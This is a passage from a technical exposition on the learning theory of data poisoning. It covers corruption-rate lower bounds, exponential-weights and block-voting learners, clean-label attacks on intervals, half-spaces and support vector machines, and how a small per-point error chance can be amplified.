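F thus rises by at least a half between 49% and 51%. Divide this range into 100 steps of 0.02 percentage points, and F must rise by at least 0.5 points over one of them. The adversary chooses the bias in the middle of that step. If the toss to be predicted is heads, it alters about 0.01% of the sample to make the coin's bias appear to be at the lower end of the step. If the toss is tails, it makes the bias appear to be at the upper end. The excess error is then at least half the rise in F, or 0.25 points.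 In general, this argument gives a lower bound of order √η on the excess error.

For a class of VC dimension V, Chornomaz and colleagues use V coins, one for each point in a shattered set. The adversary uses its whole corruption budget on the coin that the learner has to predict. That coin accounts for 1/V of the sample, so its corruption rate is Vη and the excess error is of order √(Vη). The biases must be independent random draws, because otherwise the learner might infer the target coin's bias from the other coins. The draws come from a finite set that does not depend on the sample size, so for every learner there is a single distribution that forces this error at infinitely many sample sizes.

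For V = 10 and η = 0.1%, with constants and logarithms dropped, Vη is 1% and √(Vη) is 10%. The targeted adversary is therefore much more harmful when no rule fits the clean data. The constants are large, and at these values the proven upper bound on the excess error is above 100%.

### Choosing rules with exponential weights

Chornomaz and colleagues reach the √(Vη) rate with a learner that picks a rule at random, favouring those with fewer mistakes. For a finite class of m rules, it picks each rule with probability proportional to e^(−λL), where L is the share of the sample that the rule gets wrong and λ = √(ln m/η). Researchers in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result, also use this method and call it the *exponential mechanism*.

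Increasing λ makes the learner more accurate but less stable. On average, the chosen rule's share of mistakes exceeds the lowest by at most ln m/λ. The adversary can change each L by at most η, which changes the probability of any answer by at most order λη. The chosen λ makes ln m/λ and λη both equal to √(η ln m).

With 1,000 rules and η = 0.1%, λ is about 83 and each term is about 8%. A rule that makes mistakes on an extra 5% of the sample is 64 times less likely to be chosen, but the adversary can change the odds between two rules by at most about 18%.

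For an infinite class, the learner first draws about √(V/η) examples at random and keeps one rule for each way the class can label their points. The logarithm of the number of rules kept is of order V, up to a logarithmic factor. The probability that the draw includes a false example is again at most about √(Vη). With V = 10 and η = 0.1%, the learner draws about 100 examples, and this probability is at most about 10%.

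### Why revealing the random bits does no harm

Gao and colleagues distinguish adversaries that know the learner's random bits from those that do not. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any randomised learner can be converted into one with the same guarantee against an adversary that sees its random bits. Seeing the bits therefore does not let the adversary force an error near 100% again, even though the learner is deterministic once they are fixed.

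The new learner draws one number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For any sample and test point, it answers "yes" if r is at most the original learner's probability of answering "yes". Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the original probability is 60%, and the adversary can lower it only as far as 55%. The adversary can then get a "no" only when r is above 55%, so the failure rate is 45%, the same as if r were secret.

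It matters that the learner uses a single number r for every possible sample. If it tossed a fresh coin for each one, an adversary that knew all the results could search the many permitted samples for one whose coin gave the wrong answer. For each r, there is some distribution on which the learner would do badly, but the adversary has to choose the distribution before the learner draws r.

### Attacks with correctly labelled examples

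In a *clean-label attack*, the adversary can only add examples, and each must have its correct label. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues studied this attack in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021), assuming that the adversary can add any number of examples and that some rule in the class is always correct.

Such an attack cannot raise ERM's overall error much, because ERM still fits all the clean examples. But the adversary can choose where the mistakes fall. Suppose the class consists of intervals, the correct answer is "no" everywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner answers "yes" on the longest interval without a "no" example. With 1,000 random examples, this interval covers about 0.7% of the range. The adversary can add "no" examples everywhere except around the test point, so that the gap around that point becomes the longest. It can cause a mistake at nearly any test point it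 chooses, while the learner's overall error stays below 1%.

A learner that returns the shortest interval containing all the "yes" examples does not have this problem. New correct examples can only extend its interval towards the true one, so they never cause a mistake. The same approach works for every class closed under intersection, such as conjunctions and rectangles. Blum and colleagues also give learners that resist unlimited additions for every class with V = 1 and for unions of a fixed number of intervals.

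Half-spaces in two or more dimensions are vulnerable to such attacks. In one version of the proof, the points lie on a sphere and the true half-space labels a round cap "yes", including its edge. All the clean data come from this edge. The adversary adds "no" points on the edge of a second cap of the same size, which touches the first at the test point. The same data could arise if the second cap were the "no" region, everything else were "yes", and the adversary had added the "yes" points on the first edge. The test point has opposite labels in the two cases, so no learner can do better than guessing.

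If a margin separates the clean points from the boundary, half-spaces become learnable under this attack, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates d.

#### One point against a support vector machine

A support vector machine returns the half-space whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. On clean data, it needs only about V/ε examples to reach an expected error of ε. Blum and colleagues show that adding a single correctly labelled example can make it misclassify a chosen test point.

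In their construction, most of the probability is on one "no" point, and the rest is spread over half a sphere of "yes" points. In high dimensions, two random points on this half-sphere are almost always nearly at right angles as seen from the centre, so no "yes" example is close to the test point. The adversary adds one "no" example just across the true boundary, in the direction of the test point. This example is closer to the test point than any "yes" example, and the machine's new boundary puts the test point on the "no" side.

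To limit the share of attackable points to ε, the machine needs at least e^(d/128)/(768ε) examples. For d = 4,000 and ε = 1%, that is about five trillion. Without an attack, about 400,000 examples are enough for an expected error of 1%.

#### A limited number of additions

If the adversary can add at most t examples, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. The learner of Blum and colleagues also splits the training data, here into 10t + 1 random blocks, and has the rules trained on each block vote. The added examples fall in at most t blocks, so the fraction of test points where the adversary can cause an error is at most a small multiple of the error of a rule trained on one block.

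This takes on the order of Vt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. For V = 10, t = 100 and ε = 5%, that is about 20,000 examples, ignoring constants. Some classes require nearly as many. The method also works if the added examples have false labels, so requiring correct labels helps the learner little in the worst case.

### Amplifying a small chance of error

Blum and colleagues also describe work by Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and others on attacks aimed at a single chosen test point. If a learner trained on clean data has a non-negligible chance of failing at that point, an adversary can raise the chance to nearly 100% by replacing about √n of the n training examples, up to logarithmic factors, and all the replacements can have correct labels.

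The reason is the same as for the poisoned coin. Suppose the learner gets the chosen point wrong on 1% of clean samples of size 10,000. Talagrand's theorem implies that the adversary can turn at least 98% of clean samples into one of these bad samples by replacing at most 300 examples. The bad samples are themselves possible clean samples, so the adversary never has to use a false label.

An average error of 1% can therefore mean very different risks. If a learner is always wrong on the same 1% of points, this attack gains nothing at the others, but if it is wrong at each point on 1% of training samples, the adversary can make it fail almost anywhere. A vote among rules trained on many blocks protects against this, because if each rule has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at a point, the chance that half of them are wrong there is negligible.
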